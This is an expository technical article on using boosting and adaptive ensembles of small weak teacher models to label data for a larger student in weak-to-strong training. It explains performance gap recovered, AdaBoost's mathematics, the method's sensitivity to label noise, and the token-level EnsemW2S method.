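# Boosting and adaptive ensembles of weak teacher models in weak-to-strong training

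## Weak-to-strong training and the case for several teachers

Weak-to-strong training means training a large language model (the strong student) on labels from a smaller, less accurate one (the weak teacher). Researchers study it because it resembles a problem they expect with future AI systems, when people will have to supervise models that are better than they are at the task. Most experiments use a single teacher. A few use boosting, in which several small models train one after another, each concentrating on what the earlier ones got wrong, and then vote on the labels. Boosting is decades old, but its use on language-model teachers is recent and the evidence for it is limited. Most of the measurements come from one group, centred on the University of Maryland, and the largest student in them has about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current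 standards.

### The original experiment

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), addresses a problem with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for training assistants such as ChatGPT. In this method, people rate a model's outputs, and training reinforces the outputs they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, human raters can't reliably judge whether the code is safe or does what the user wanted. Studying this problem directly would require a superhuman model, so the team used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman one.

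The experiment has three steps. First, the researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels, meaning they continue its training on examples of one task with the correct answers attached. This model is the weak teacher. They run it on fresh examples and keep its predictions, called pseudo-labels, to use in place of true labels. Second, they fine-tune the large model on the pseudo-labels to produce the strong student. Third, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on true labels to measure how well it performs with perfect supervision. Burns and colleagues call this last model the strong ceiling, and later work on boosted teachers calls it the oracle. The researchers can train it only because they have the correct answers, which nobody would have in the situation the experiment imitates.

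For the language tasks, the team converted 22 public datasets into yes-or-no questions, so that guessing scores 50%. They split each dataset in half, trained the teacher on one half and had it label the other. They kept questions about the same passage in the same half so that the teacher wouldn't label examples it had partly seen. The teacher's pseudo-labels were probabilities ("yes, 0.8") rather than bare answers. The team also tried two other tasks, solving chess puzzles and predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer.

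The argument for why a student would end up better than the labels it learns from is that a large pretrained model already represents most of what the task requires. The teacher's labels only need to show which task is meant, and they may do that even with a fair number of mistakes. But the student could just as plausibly learn those mistakes, since it is trained to reproduce all of the teacher's answers, including the wrong ones.

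### Performance gap recovered

To place a student between these two outcomes, Burns and colleagues defined the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − teacher accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − teacher accuracy)

Suppose the teacher answers 60% of test questions correctly, the student 70% and the oracle 80%. The student has closed 10 points of the 20-point gap between teacher and oracle, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 1 means that the student does as well as if it had trained on true labels. EleutherAI, a research group that ran its own weak-to-strong experiments, points out that a student that imitates its teacher perfectly, flaws included, gets a PGR of 0.

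In the original experiment nearly every PGR was positive, but the size varied widely by task. On the language datasets, PGR stayed above 0.2 even for the widest gaps in size between teacher and student, and it was often above 0.5 for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was close to zero with the smallest teachers. On predicting human preferences between chatbot replies, the task closest to how companies train assistants, it was usually about 0.1. Adding a term to the training objective that favors the student's own confident answers then raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest teacher and the largest student. That method leaves the teacher unchanged, whereas boosting tries to produce better pseudo-labels, so in principle one could use both.

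When the teacher changes, PGR depends on which teacher's accuracy is used as the baseline. In the same example, suppose that an ensemble of teachers (several models whose outputs are combined into one prediction) reaches 68% instead of 60%, and that the student then reaches 74% instead of 70%. Measured from the ensemble, PGR is still 6/12, or 0.5, although the student is four points better. Measured from the original single teacher, it is 14/20, or 0.7. Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines, so a comparison that mixes them is meaningless. The first version of *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2024), the main work on boosted teachers, used the single model's accuracy as the teacher's.

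The ratio also becomes unstable when the teacher and oracle have similar accuracy. With a teacher at 78% and an oracle at 80%, a student at 81% has a PGR of 1.5 and a student at 76% has a PGR of −1. On a small test set, that five-point difference between students can be mostly noise. Agrawal and colleagues found extremely large and negative values and concluded that PGR is "not very informative" on its own. Plain accuracy, reported alongside PGR, is usually easier to interpret.

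### Two meanings of "weak-to-strong"

The phrase has an older meaning, from the mathematical theory of learning, and the two are easy to confuse because boosted teachers involve both.

In learning theory, a weak learner is a training procedure whose output is only slightly better than guessing. On yes-or-no questions, its error rate is at most 1/2 − γ, where the advantage γ is a small positive number. A strong learner can, with high probability, reach any desired accuracy if it gets enough examples. In the late 1980s, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether every weak learner can be converted into a strong one, a question that became known as the hypothesis boosting problem. *Strength of weak learnability* (Schapire, 1989) showed that this is possible and gave an explicit method. The result applies in the distribution-free model of learning, which makes the demanding assumption that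 the weak learner beats guessing however the examples are distributed, not just on the original dataset.

This older usage is still current. *Optimal Weak to Strong Learning* (2022) presents an algorithm that turns a weak learner into a strong one with less training data than AdaBoost, the classic boosting method. *The Many Faces of Optimal Weak-to-Strong Learning* (2024) appeared months after the OpenAI experiment and continues the same line of work. In both papers, "strong" describes the vote of many weak classifiers. These classifiers all learn from true labels, and they do not supervise a large model.

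In alignment research (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), the strong model exists from the start but lacks good labels. No theorem guarantees that it will reach any particular accuracy, and researchers have to measure whether it even beats its teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trace the general idea of converting weak into strong back to boosting, but consider teacher-student training, or distillation, the closest relative of the OpenAI setup. In distillation, a smaller student typically learns to imitate a larger teacher, the reverse of the sizes in weak-to-strong training.

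Boosted teachers apply an idea from learning theory to an alignment problem. Boosting combines several small models, all with access to true labels, into a more accurate labeller. This labeller then produces pseudo-labels for a large student that sees no true labels for those examples. Any guarantee from learning theory covers at most the first step, building the combined labeller.

### Ensembles, bagging and boosting

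An ensemble can only help if its members differ, because identical models give identical votes. The two standard ways of building an ensemble differ in how they create this variety.

Bagging trains each model independently on its own random resample of the data, in which some examples repeat and others are missing, and then combines the models' predictions by an equal vote. This mostly reduces chance errors, such as a mistake that one model makes because of the particular examples in its resample. The models can train at the same time because none depends on another.

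Boosting deliberately makes the models differ. The first model trains on the original data. The examples it gets wrong then receive more weight, and the second model trains on the reweighted data. This continues for T rounds, with one new model per round. At the end the models vote, and each vote is multiplied by a weight α, which is larger for models with fewer errors. Each new model must reach a minimum accuracy on the reweighted data (the weak-learning condition), or the procedure stops. Because the models have to train in sequence, boosting is slower than bagging when there is plenty of hardware. AdaBoost is the best-known version, and most work on language-model teachers adapts it.

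In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already applied AdaBoost and gradient boosting to weak teachers. Gradient boosting fits each new model to the negative gradient of the previous models' error. Agrawal and colleagues describe the gains as limited.

### Random and easy-to-hard splits

Every weak-to-strong experiment has to divide its data between teacher and student, and how it does so matters. A random split, as in the original language experiments, gives both halves the same mix of questions, so the teacher labels the same kind of material it trained on.

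People who supervise a more capable system can supply correct answers only to questions within their reach, but they want the system for harder ones. An easy-to-hard split is meant to imitate this situation. The teacher trains on easy examples with true labels, then writes pseudo-labels for hard ones. The student trains on those pseudo-labels and is also tested on hard examples. Burns and colleagues had studied a simpler form of the problem, in which a model trains on true labels for easy examples without a teacher. On chess puzzles, models trained only on easy ones did well on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as models with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

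Chess puzzles come with difficulty ratings, but most question sets don't, so Agrawal and colleagues used cross-validation to rate the examples themselves. They cut a dataset into several parts, trained a small model on all but one, tested it on the part left out, and repeated this until every example had been tested. They rated examples with more errors as harder. The small model was GPT-2 for yes-or-no classification and the 160-million-parameter Pythia model for question answering. The ratings therefore measure difficulty for a very small language model, which may have little to do with what a person finds hard.

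The difference in difficulty between the easy and hard questions is also fairly small. In the first version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues trained models on either the easy or the hard part, with true labels both times, and tested them on hard questions. On QuaRTz, which tests reasoning about qualitative relationships, a 2.8-billion-parameter model scored 66.8% after easy training and 70.4% after hard training. On ARC, a set of science exam questions, the same model scored 25.1% after easy training and 26.7% after hard training. A 160-million-parameter model did slightly better on hard QuaRTz questions after training on easy ones. These gaps of a few points are much smaller than the gap between what people can check and what they can't, so results on these splits are best read with caution.

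### Why use several teachers

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds on the student's error in classification, and traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. On this analysis, the teacher should be accurate on new data and well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. This supports using a better teacher, but that could be a single bigger model, so the case for several small teachers rests on two further claims.

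One problem with a single teacher is that its errors are systematic. A student with enough data could average out random mistakes, but it can learn mistakes that follow a pattern. Burns and colleagues found signs of this, as their students agreed with the teacher noticeably more often than the teacher was right. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they must share mistakes on at least 10% of all answers. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its true accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. However, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones did, so the problem may be less severe than it sounds, at least when the teacher is also a model. Burns and colleagues expect it to be worse with human teachers, since large models learn from huge amounts of human writing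 and may be very good at predicting human mistakes.

Agrawal and colleagues write that a single supervisor often gives "biased, inconsistent, or incomplete" signals. Whether more teachers fix this depends on how much their errors overlap. If three teachers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. If all three fail on the same questions, the vote is right 70% of the time and the two extra teachers add nothing. Copies of one pretrained model, fine-tuned on the same labelled data, are presumably closer to the second case unless something makes their errors differ. The reweighting in boosting is meant to do this, but it can't do much about a mistake that every model of that size makes.

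The other claim is that a better single supervisor may not exist. In the first version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues suppose a "dearth of strong supervisors" alongside plenty of weak ones, and the later version gives the example of human experts in different fields. This is a reasonable description of the future problem, since if no person can check a system's work, the only option of the two is to ask several people rather than hire a more capable one. In the experiments, however, a better supervisor nearly always exists. Agrawal and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and anyone with the compute for five small teachers could consider one larger teacher instead, so these two options need a separate comparison at equal compute.

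The human analogy is also loose because a chemist and a lawyer already know different things before they supervise a model. The teachers in these experiments start as the same small model with the same labelled examples, so any differences between them must come from the training procedure.

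## Training small language models in sequence with AdaBoost

AdaBoost, short for adaptive boosting, is an algorithm for yes-or-no questions that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire designed in the 1990s. Earlier boosting methods required knowing in advance how much better than guessing each model would be. AdaBoost measures this in every round and sets its weights accordingly. Agrawal and colleagues used it unchanged to build teachers for yes-or-no science questions, fine-tuning a new small language model in each round. Longer answers require a multi-class version.

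### The algorithm

Write each correct answer y as +1 for yes and −1 for no, and a model's prediction h(x) in the same way. With m labelled examples, AdaBoost runs as follows:

1. Give every example the weight 1/m, so that the weights sum to 1.
2. Train a model on the weighted examples.
3. Add up the weights of the examples it gets wrong. This sum is the weighted error ε. If ε is 1/2 or more, stop.
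4. Give the model the vote weight α = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε).
5. Multiply the weight of every wrong example by e^α and of every right one by e^−α, then rescale so that the weights sum to 1 again.
6. Go back to step 2, until there are T models.

The final prediction is the sign of the weighted sum α₁h₁(x) + α₂h₂(x) + … + α_T h_T(x). A model's vote weight α is 0 when its weighted error is 50%, 0.42 at 30%, 1.10 at 10% and 2.30 at 1%.

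Training code can apply the example weights to a neural network in two ways. It can scale each example's update by its weight, or it can randomly draw a new training set in which examples with higher weights are more likely to appear and may appear several times.

### Two rounds on ten examples

If there are ten examples, each starts with a weight of 0.1. The first model gets examples 8, 9 and 10 wrong, so ε is 0.3 and α is 0.42. Step 5 multiplies the weights of the three wrong examples by 1.53 and the weights of the seven right ones by 0.65. After rescaling, each wrong example weighs 1/6 (about 0.167) and each right one 1/14 (about 0.071), so the three wrong examples now make up exactly half of the total weight.

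The second model trains on these new weights. Suppose it gets examples 8, 9 and 10 right but misses 1, 2 and 3. It makes as many mistakes as the first model, but on examples with lower weights, so its weighted error is 3/14, or about 0.21, and its vote weight is 0.65. After the second reweighting, examples 1 to 3 weigh 1/6 each, examples 4 to 7 weigh 1/22 each, and examples 8 to 10 weigh 7/66 each.

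With only two models, voting doesn't improve on the second model, because its larger weight decides every disagreement. The benefit starts with a third model. Suppose it misses examples 4 to 7, which gives it a weighted error of 0.18 and a vote weight of 0.75. Any two of the three models can now outvote the other, and at most one model is wrong on each example, so the vote gets all ten right. Individually, the models got seven, seven and six right. This is a very favourable case because the three sets of mistakes don't overlap.

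Whatever the value of ε, reweighting leaves half the total weight on the examples the model got wrong and half on those it got right. Before reweighting, the wrong examples have a total weight of ε and the right ones 1 − ε. Multiplying the wrong examples' weights by e^α, which equals √((1 − ε)/ε), and the right examples' weights by e^−α brings both totals to √(ε(1 − ε)). Rescaling then makes each total one half. The model that has just trained therefore has an error of exactly 50% on the new weights. If the next round produced the same model again, its vote weight would be zero. A model can get below 50% only by answering some of the previously missed examples correctly.

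This protects against repeating the latest model but not an older one. In the example above, a copy of the first model would have a weighted error of 32% in the third round and would pass.

### The training-error bound and the margin

The reason boosting works on the training data is a short piece of algebra. For any example, the quantity exp(−y(α₁h₁(x) + … + α_T h_T(x))) is at least 1 when the vote is wrong and positive when it is right. The share of training examples that the vote gets wrong is therefore no larger than the average of this quantity. The reweighting in step 5 multiplies by the same exponentials, one round at a time, and the total before rescaling is 2√(ε(1 − ε)) in each round. Multiplying the rounds together gives the bound:

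training error ≤ 2√(ε₁(1 − ε₁)) × 2√(ε₂(1 − ε₂)) × … × 2√(ε_T(1 − ε_T))

Each factor is below 1 as long as its model beats guessing on its own weighted data, so the bound shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. The bound is loose, though. In the ten-example case, it is 0.58 after three rounds, when the training error is already zero. If every model had a weighted error of 30%, the bound would take 27 rounds to fall below 1/10, which is low enough to guarantee no errors on ten examples. With models at 40% error, it takes about 226 rounds to guarantee a training error under 1%.

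The language-model experiments use far fewer rounds than this. Agrawal and colleagues ran ten on yes-or-no questions. In one of their GPT-2 runs, the weighted errors give a product of about 0.37 after ten rounds, so the bound guarantees a training error of at most 37%. The first GPT-2 model alone had a training error of 28.7%, which is already below that bound.

Teachers have to label new questions, so the goal is a low error on those questions rather than on the training examples. Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1997), in *Boosting the margin*, started from the observation that test error usually doesn't rise even when the vote becomes very large, and often keeps falling after the training error has reached zero. This is surprising because adding models makes the vote more complicated, which ought to lead to overfitting, where the vote fits the training examples more closely but gets worse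 on new ones.

They explain this by the margin, which measures how decisively the vote gets an example right. It is the vote weight on the correct answer minus the vote weight on the wrong one, divided by the total vote weight, so it runs from −1 to 1. After three rounds in the example above, the vote gets every example right, but the margin is only 0.18 for examples 4 to 7, compared with 0.54 for examples 8 to 10. Examples with small margins carry the most weight in the next round, so further models tend to raise the smallest margins even after no training errors remain.

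The theory bounds test error by the sum of two terms. The first is the share of training examples with a margin below some threshold θ. The second grows with the complexity of a single weak learner and shrinks with more data and a higher θ. It doesn't depend on the number of rounds, which is why a vote of hundreds of models can avoid overfitting.

### What changes with a fine-tuned language model

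The traditional weak learner is something like a decision stump, a rule that compares one feature with a threshold ("is the patient over 50?"). A stump is too simple to memorise a dataset, so its training error is a fair guide to its error on new data. By contrast, even a small fine-tuned language model has tens of millions of parameters and can memorise quite a lot.

The gap is large in Agrawal and colleagues' runs on SciQ, a crowdsourced set of multiple-choice science questions that they converted into yes-or-no form. The table covers the first round on a random split. Its last column gives the α that AdaBoost's formula produces from the test error instead of the training error.

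| Teacher | Training error | α used | Test accuracy | α from test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 28.7% | 0.46 | 61.0% | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 19.6% | 0.71 | 65.3% | 0.32 |
| GPT-2 Large | 3.4% | 1.68 | 67.3% | 0.36 |
| GPT-2 XL | 24.4% | 0.56 | 67.3% | 0.36 |

GPT-2 Large gets 3.4% of its training questions wrong and 33% of new ones. AdaBoost uses only the training error to reweight the data. It always gives the missed examples half of the total weight, so in the second model's training data, 3.4% of the questions count as much as all the others combined, and each of them weighs about 15 times as much as it did at the start. The kinds of questions that the first model gets wrong on the test set mostly look solved in training, so the reweighting does not emphasize them.

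The second GPT-2 Large model fit the reweighted data well, with a weighted error of 12.5% where the first model would have had 50%, but this didn't carry over to new questions. The combined teacher's accuracy stayed between 65.8% and 67.8% for the remaining rounds and finished at 66.9%, slightly below the single model. In another run with the same model it rose from 66.4% to 68.3%, so differences of a point or two are probably noise. GPT-2 XL behaved more like a textbook weak learner. Its weighted error climbed from 24.4% to 37.4% as the rounds became harder, and the combined teacher gained three points, from 67.3% to 70.3%. Teachers with more training errors don't always gain more from boosting, since GPT-2 had the most training errors and gained less than a point in the run shown in the table.

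The vote weights are inflated by different factors, which distorts the vote because it depends on the ratios between them. In one GPT-2 Large run, the first model trained on the unweighted data, nearly memorised it and received an α of 1.68, while the nine later models received between 0.97 and 1.13. Nothing suggests that the first model is more reliable on new questions than the others. AdaBoost does still give very little weight to models that fail outright. In the other GPT-2 Large run, the third model had a weighted error of 48.1%, and its vote weight of 0.04 nearly removed it from the ensemble.

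With the easy-to-hard split, training error is no longer useful. The first GPT-2 teacher missed 1.3% of the easy questions it trained on and received an α of 2.18, but its accuracy on hard questions was 36.2%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. The hard questions are by construction the ones that GPT-2 tends to get wrong, but they are also the kind the teacher has to label. The formula would give an α of −0.28 if applied to this test accuracy, and the ensemble would do better by reversing the model's answers.

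Agrawal and colleagues say they chose AdaBoost for its effect on the margin, because larger margins tend to go with better accuracy on new data. This argument is weak for a model that has memorised its training set. A single model's answer gets the whole vote, so every training example it gets right already has the maximum margin of 1. GPT-2 Large has that margin on 96.6% of the training set before boosting begins. The first term of the two-term bound is then close to its minimum, so the 29-point difference between training and test error has to come from the second term, which depends on the complexity of the individual model and does not change with more rounds.

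### Prompted language models as weak learners

One way to avoid memorisation is to skip fine-tuning. In *Language models are weak learners*, Manikandan, Jiang and Kolter (2023) boosted a language model only through its prompts. They used tabular data, such as medical records with one patient per row, and Curie, a mid-sized version of OpenAI's GPT-3 which they say has 13 billion parameters.

First the language model rewrites each row as a short description in plain English, with numbers replaced by words such as "low" or "high". The whole table doesn't fit in the prompt, so the researchers sample descriptions using AdaBoost's weights. The model then writes a summary of these examples, such as what distinguishes patients who relapse from those who don't, and this summary serves as the weak learner. To classify a new row, the researchers give the model the summary and the row's description.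 They compute the weighted error over the full training set, and if the summary does no better than guessing, they draw new examples and try again. Otherwise they give the summary a vote weight and begin the next round. They use a separate validation set to choose the number of rounds.

The retries are necessary because only about one summary in three was meaningful in the tuning experiments. Some of the bad ones merely stated that the data described different types of vehicle.

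Boosted summaries had a lower test error than the best single summary on 17 of 18 datasets and the same error on the other. The datasets had between 73 and 846 rows, and the average improvement was 6.6 percentage points. The comparison is fairly demanding because the single summary was the best of about 25 candidates, whereas boosting accepted the first one that beat guessing. On a dataset about proteins in *E. coli*, the error fell from 48% to 27%.

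XGBoost, a widely used program for tabular data that boosts decision trees, had a lower error than the boosted summaries on 12 of the 18 datasets. On one that classifies wines by their chemistry, the errors were 4% for XGBoost and 32% for the summaries. The six datasets on which the summaries did better all had 306 rows or fewer, where the language model's general knowledge can make up for the lack of data. The smallest of these had a test set of only about 29 rows, so a few different answers could change which method did better. Manikandan and colleagues attribute the summaries' losses partly to the model's poor handling of numbers, which may be much less of a problem in newer models.

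A summary of a few sentences is attractive for boosting because it has no room to memorise hundreds of rows. Its training error should therefore be a better guide to its reliability than that of a fine-tuned model, although the published results don't compare the two directly. However, a summary can be too weak. The researchers found that on larger datasets, summaries of a small sample may at some point no longer reduce the weighted error over the whole training set. They also mention an intermediate approach from concurrent work, which is to train only a small network on top of the language model's final internal state and boost that network. None of these experiments involved a larger student, so they show that language models can be boosted, but not whether the resulting labels would make good supervision.

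### Wrong labels

AdaBoost cannot distinguish a hard question from a mislabeled one. In both cases, the answers from successive models don't match the label, so AdaBoost keeps increasing the question's weight.

Suppose example 10 of the ten above has a wrong label and every model gives the true answer. In each round with a weighted error of 30%, the weight of this example grows by a factor of 1.67. After three such rounds, it rises from 10% of the total weight to 46%. A fourth model that gives the true answer then has a weighted error of at least 46%, close to the point where the algorithm stops. A model that reproduces the wrong label can have a much lower error and so a much larger vote. The weight grows even faster when the models fit most of their data. With the errors in the GPT-2 Large run, an example that the first three models all missed would weigh almost 300 times as much as at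 the start.

Long and Servedio (2008), in *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters*, proved that AdaBoost can fail under even the mildest kind of label noise, in which each label flips independently with a fixed probability. For any such probability above zero and below one half, they constructed a dataset of four examples that AdaBoost learns perfectly from clean labels but half of which it misclassifies after training on noisy ones. The proof covers every boosting method that minimises a convex penalty on the margin, including AdaBoost and several variants designed to cope better with noise.

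Each example in the construction is a point with two coordinates, and the correct label is always +1. One point lies at (1, 0), two identical points lie at (γ, −γ) and one lies at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small positive number. The sign of the first coordinate classifies all four correctly. Noise adds some copies of the point at (1, 0) with the label −1. A rule based on the first coordinate classifies this point with high confidence, so each noisy copy counts as a large error, which a convex penalty weights heavily. The booster can lower its total penalty by relying more on the second coordinate, which also suits the point at (γ, 5γ). It shifts so far that it misclassifies the two points at (γ, −γ), because these small errors add less to the total penalty than the shift removes.

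In the journal version, published under the same title, Long and Servedio (2010) showed that the result holds even with early stopping, a common remedy for overfitting, or with a limit on the vote weights. Some boosting methods do tolerate random noise. They send each example through a branching series of classifiers instead of adding up votes, and for any noise rate below one half, their accuracy can get arbitrarily close to one minus that rate.

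It is unclear how much of this applies to language models. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the failure comes from restricting the final rule to a linear separator (a straight line, in two dimensions), not from the penalty or the boosting algorithm. A language model is far more flexible than a linear rule on two coordinates, so the four-point example is a poor guide to how it would behave. But people had often observed that AdaBoost can do badly on noisy data before Long and Servedio proved their theorem, and that observation was their starting point. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness.

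The weak teachers learn from benchmark answers, which are mostly correct. Labels from human supervisors would probably contain more mistakes, especially on difficult questions. The models also struggle with these questions, so AdaBoost gives them more weight. Flipping a known share of the teachers' training labels would show how quickly the ensemble loses its advantage over a single teacher.

Human mistakes also follow patterns, unlike random noise. If labellers consistently fall for the same misleading argument, a language model trained on their labels can learn to make the same mistake. Its answers then match the labels, so the weighted error stays low and AdaBoost gives those examples no extra weight. Every model in the ensemble may learn this mistake, in which case the ensemble votes for the wrong label by a large margin and the student trains on it.

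## Extending boosting to generated text, token by token

The original AdaBoost combines yes-or-no answers, but a language model normally answers in text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Agrawal and colleagues' EnsemW2S method, published in October 2024, treats each token prediction as a separate classification problem and applies boosting to these predictions. Their 2025 revision keeps the algorithm, adds a theorem about its training error and tests it on newer models. They also posted the revised text as a separate entry in May 2025, which is easy to mistake for a second study.

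### Why AdaBoost doesn't apply directly

AdaBoost's 50% limit on the weighted error is lenient for yes-or-no questions. But a language model must pick each token from tens of thousands, and it can be useful even if most of its picks are wrong. The smallest teacher in the experiments, the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, correctly predicted only about 18% of the answer tokens in new QuaRTz questions after fine-tuning. If its error on the training data was nearly as high as the 82% on new questions, AdaBoost would reject it in the first round.

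*Multi-class AdaBoost* (Zhu, Zou and colleagues, 2009) showed that the problem already appears with three classes. They boosted small decision trees on 3,000 simulated examples, using a version of AdaBoost that continues past the 50% limit. After a few rounds the weighted error rose above 50%, then settled at exactly 50%. At that value the vote weight is zero and the example weights stop changing, so every further round produced the same tree. The error on new examples began rising early and levelled off at about 53%, compared with 67% for guessing.

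Text also varies in length and wording. One teacher may write "the friction increases" and another "there is more friction", and a vote over whole answers would count these as different answers. Voting on one token at a time avoids comparing finished answers.

A harder problem is that each token depends on the ones before it, so early errors carry forward. If every token had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a ten-token answer would be entirely right only 35% of the time. In practice, the errors aren't independent. Once an answer starts with "less" instead of "more", the rest will usually continue the wrong claim fluently.

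### The training rounds

EnsemW2S starts from a small pretrained model and a set of questions with correct answers, which are the easy ones in an easy-to-hard split. Only the tokens in the answers have weights. With n answer tokens in total, the procedure is as follows:

1. Give every answer token the weight 1/n.
2. Run the pretrained model on the answers before any fine-tuning, and record the share of tokens it predicts wrongly. This is ε_pre.
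3. Randomly draw n tokens, with repetition, so that tokens with higher weights come up more often.
4. Put the drawn tokens back into their sentences, mask all the others and train a new teacher on the result.
5. Add up the weights of all the answer tokens that the new teacher predicts wrongly. This sum is the weighted error ε.
6. If ε is at least ε_pre, stop.
7. Calculate the teacher's vote weight α from ε and ε_pre. Multiply the weight of every missed token by e^α, then rescale so that the weights sum to 1.
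8. Go back to step 3, until there are T teachers.

Agrawal and colleagues trained at most five teachers on these tasks.

The masking in step 4 saves computation. To predict one token, a model has to process the question and all the earlier tokens of the answer, so treating the n drawn tokens as separate examples would repeat this work n times. Instead, the model processes the question and full answer once, and the mask excludes its predictions for the other tokens from training. Suppose the answer is "the ice melts faster" and only "melts" and "faster" are drawn. The model still processes the full answer but learns only from its predictions of those two words.

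Because the draw allows repeats, it leaves some tokens out. With equal weights, it misses about 37% of the answer tokens, so the first teacher gets no training signal from them. The experiments use this teacher as the single-teacher baseline. If the code follows the published steps, an ordinary model fine-tuned on all the answer tokens might do a little better than this baseline.

Giving each token the same starting weight also gives longer answers more influence. A 20-token answer starts with ten times the total weight of a two-token one, even though both answer a single question. Within an answer, most tokens may not matter much. If the options are "the ice melts faster" and "the ice melts slower", only the last word decides whether the answer is right, but a mistake on "melts" raises that token's weight as much as a mistake on the last word does.

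Some tokens are nearly impossible to predict because the answer could have used different words. If a teacher expects "rises" where the answer has "increases", step 5 counts this as a mistake, though it isn't really one. Such a token behaves like a mislabeled example, so its weight keeps growing. Running only five rounds limits the damage, unless the teachers fit nearly all the other tokens.

The weighted error also doesn't measure how early errors affect later tokens. In step 5, the teacher predicts each token from the question and the correct preceding tokens. When it later labels new questions, it continues from tokens that the ensemble chose, some of which will be wrong. A teacher could have a low weighted error and still recover badly from a wrong first word, and its vote weight would not reflect this.

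### The vote weight

Zhu and colleagues solved the multi-class problem by adding one term to AdaBoost's vote weight. For c classes, their formula is:

α = ln((1 − ε)/ε) + ln(c − 1)

The vote weight is now positive whenever the model's accuracy is above 1/c, which is the accuracy of guessing. With two classes the extra term is ln 1, which is zero, so the method is the same as ordinary AdaBoost. The formula for yes-or-no questions had a factor of ½ because its update also lowered the weights of examples the model got right. Here only the weights of examples it got wrong change before rescaling, which has the same effect. In the three-class simulation, the error on new examples fell quickly and was still falling after 600 rounds.

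AdaBoost is equivalent to adding models one at a time, with each addition reducing an exponential penalty on wrong answers as much as possible. Zhu and colleagues derived the extra term, ln(c − 1), by extending this penalty to c classes.

Agrawal and colleagues treat each token in the vocabulary as a class, which makes c very large. They rejected the formula because ln(c − 1) is then so large that all teachers get almost the same vote weight. They replaced the accuracy of guessing with the accuracy of the pretrained model:

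α = ln((1 − ε)/ε) + ln(ε_pre/(1 − ε_pre))

This is positive whenever ε is below ε_pre, so the weak-learning condition now requires each new teacher to have a lower weighted error than the model had before fine-tuning. The table compares the two formulas for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a pretrained model that predicts 90% of tokens incorrectly.

| Weighted error ε | α with ln(c − 1) | α with ε_pre = 0.9 |
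|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.21 | 3.58 |
| 50% | 10.82 | 2.20 |
| 80% | 9.43 | 0.81 |

Under the multi-class formula, a teacher with 20% error gets only about 1.3 times the vote of one with 80% error, compared with 4.4 times under the new formula.

The multi-class formula has another, arguably more serious, drawback at this scale. It also sets the token weights for the next round, and a vote weight of 10.82 would multiply the weight of every missed token by about 50,000. All the tokens that the last teacher got right would then together hold 0.002% of the total weight. A draw of 10,000 tokens would contain 0.2 of them on average, so the next teacher would train almost entirely on the last teacher's mistakes.

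The replacement gives more moderate numbers. Suppose the pretrained model misses 60% of the answer tokens and the first teacher misses 40%. Both terms of the formula are then ln 1.5, so α ≈ 0.81 and the weight of each missed token is multiplied by e^α = 2.25. The total weight of the missed tokens rises from 0.4 to 0.9, while the others still have 0.6. After rescaling, the missed tokens hold 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 of the weight, which is the first teacher's error on the new weights.

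This equals ε_pre for any ε. Before rescaling, the missed tokens have a total weight of ε × e^α, which is (1 − ε) × ε_pre/(1 − ε_pre), and the other tokens have a total weight of 1 − ε. The missed tokens' share of the sum is therefore ε_pre. So a copy of the latest teacher would fail the test, as it would in ordinary AdaBoost, where the corresponding figure is 50%.

The emphasis a round puts on past mistakes therefore depends on the pretrained model's error rate, ε_pre. If the pretrained model misses 20% of the tokens and the first teacher misses 10%, α is again 0.81, but the tokens the teacher missed get only 20% of the total weight. Boosting is milder for a capable pretrained model than for a weak one.

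The formula does not solve the problem of memorisation, because ε still comes from the training data. If the pretrained model misses 60% of the tokens and the first teacher only 1%, α is about 5.0. The 1% of tokens that the teacher missed then gets 60% of the weight in the next round, as with the GPT-2 Large teachers on yes-or-no questions. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this limits boosting for larger teachers. In the first version of the paper, the smallest models had the largest gains in token accuracy. The suggested reason is that sampling different tokens makes small models differ from each other, whereas large ones learn nearly everything in the data each time.

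The experiments may not have used the new formula. Agrawal and colleagues list vote weights between about 8.7 and 11.7 for the Pythia teachers. At a weighted error of 10%, the new formula gives 10.8 only if the pretrained model misses about 99.98% of the tokens. Because Pythia's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, the multi-class formula gives 10.8 at a weighted error of about 50%, and errors between about 30% and 90% produce the whole listed range. The listed values therefore look more like results of the multi-class formula, which Agrawal and colleagues rejected because it makes the vote weights nearly equal. The listed weights are also nearly equal. For the 70-million-parameter model on a random split of QuaRTz, they are about 10.8 for the first teacher and 10.7 for later ones. The paper doesn't list the weighted errors that would settle the question.

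### Writing a pseudo-label

To label a new question, EnsemW2S has every teacher compute probabilities for the first token of the answer. It multiplies each teacher's probabilities by that teacher's vote weight, adds them up and rescales the totals to sum to 1. It then randomly draws one token from this combined distribution. Every teacher receives the chosen token, whether or not it gave that token a high probability, and predicts the next one. This continues until the answer is complete.

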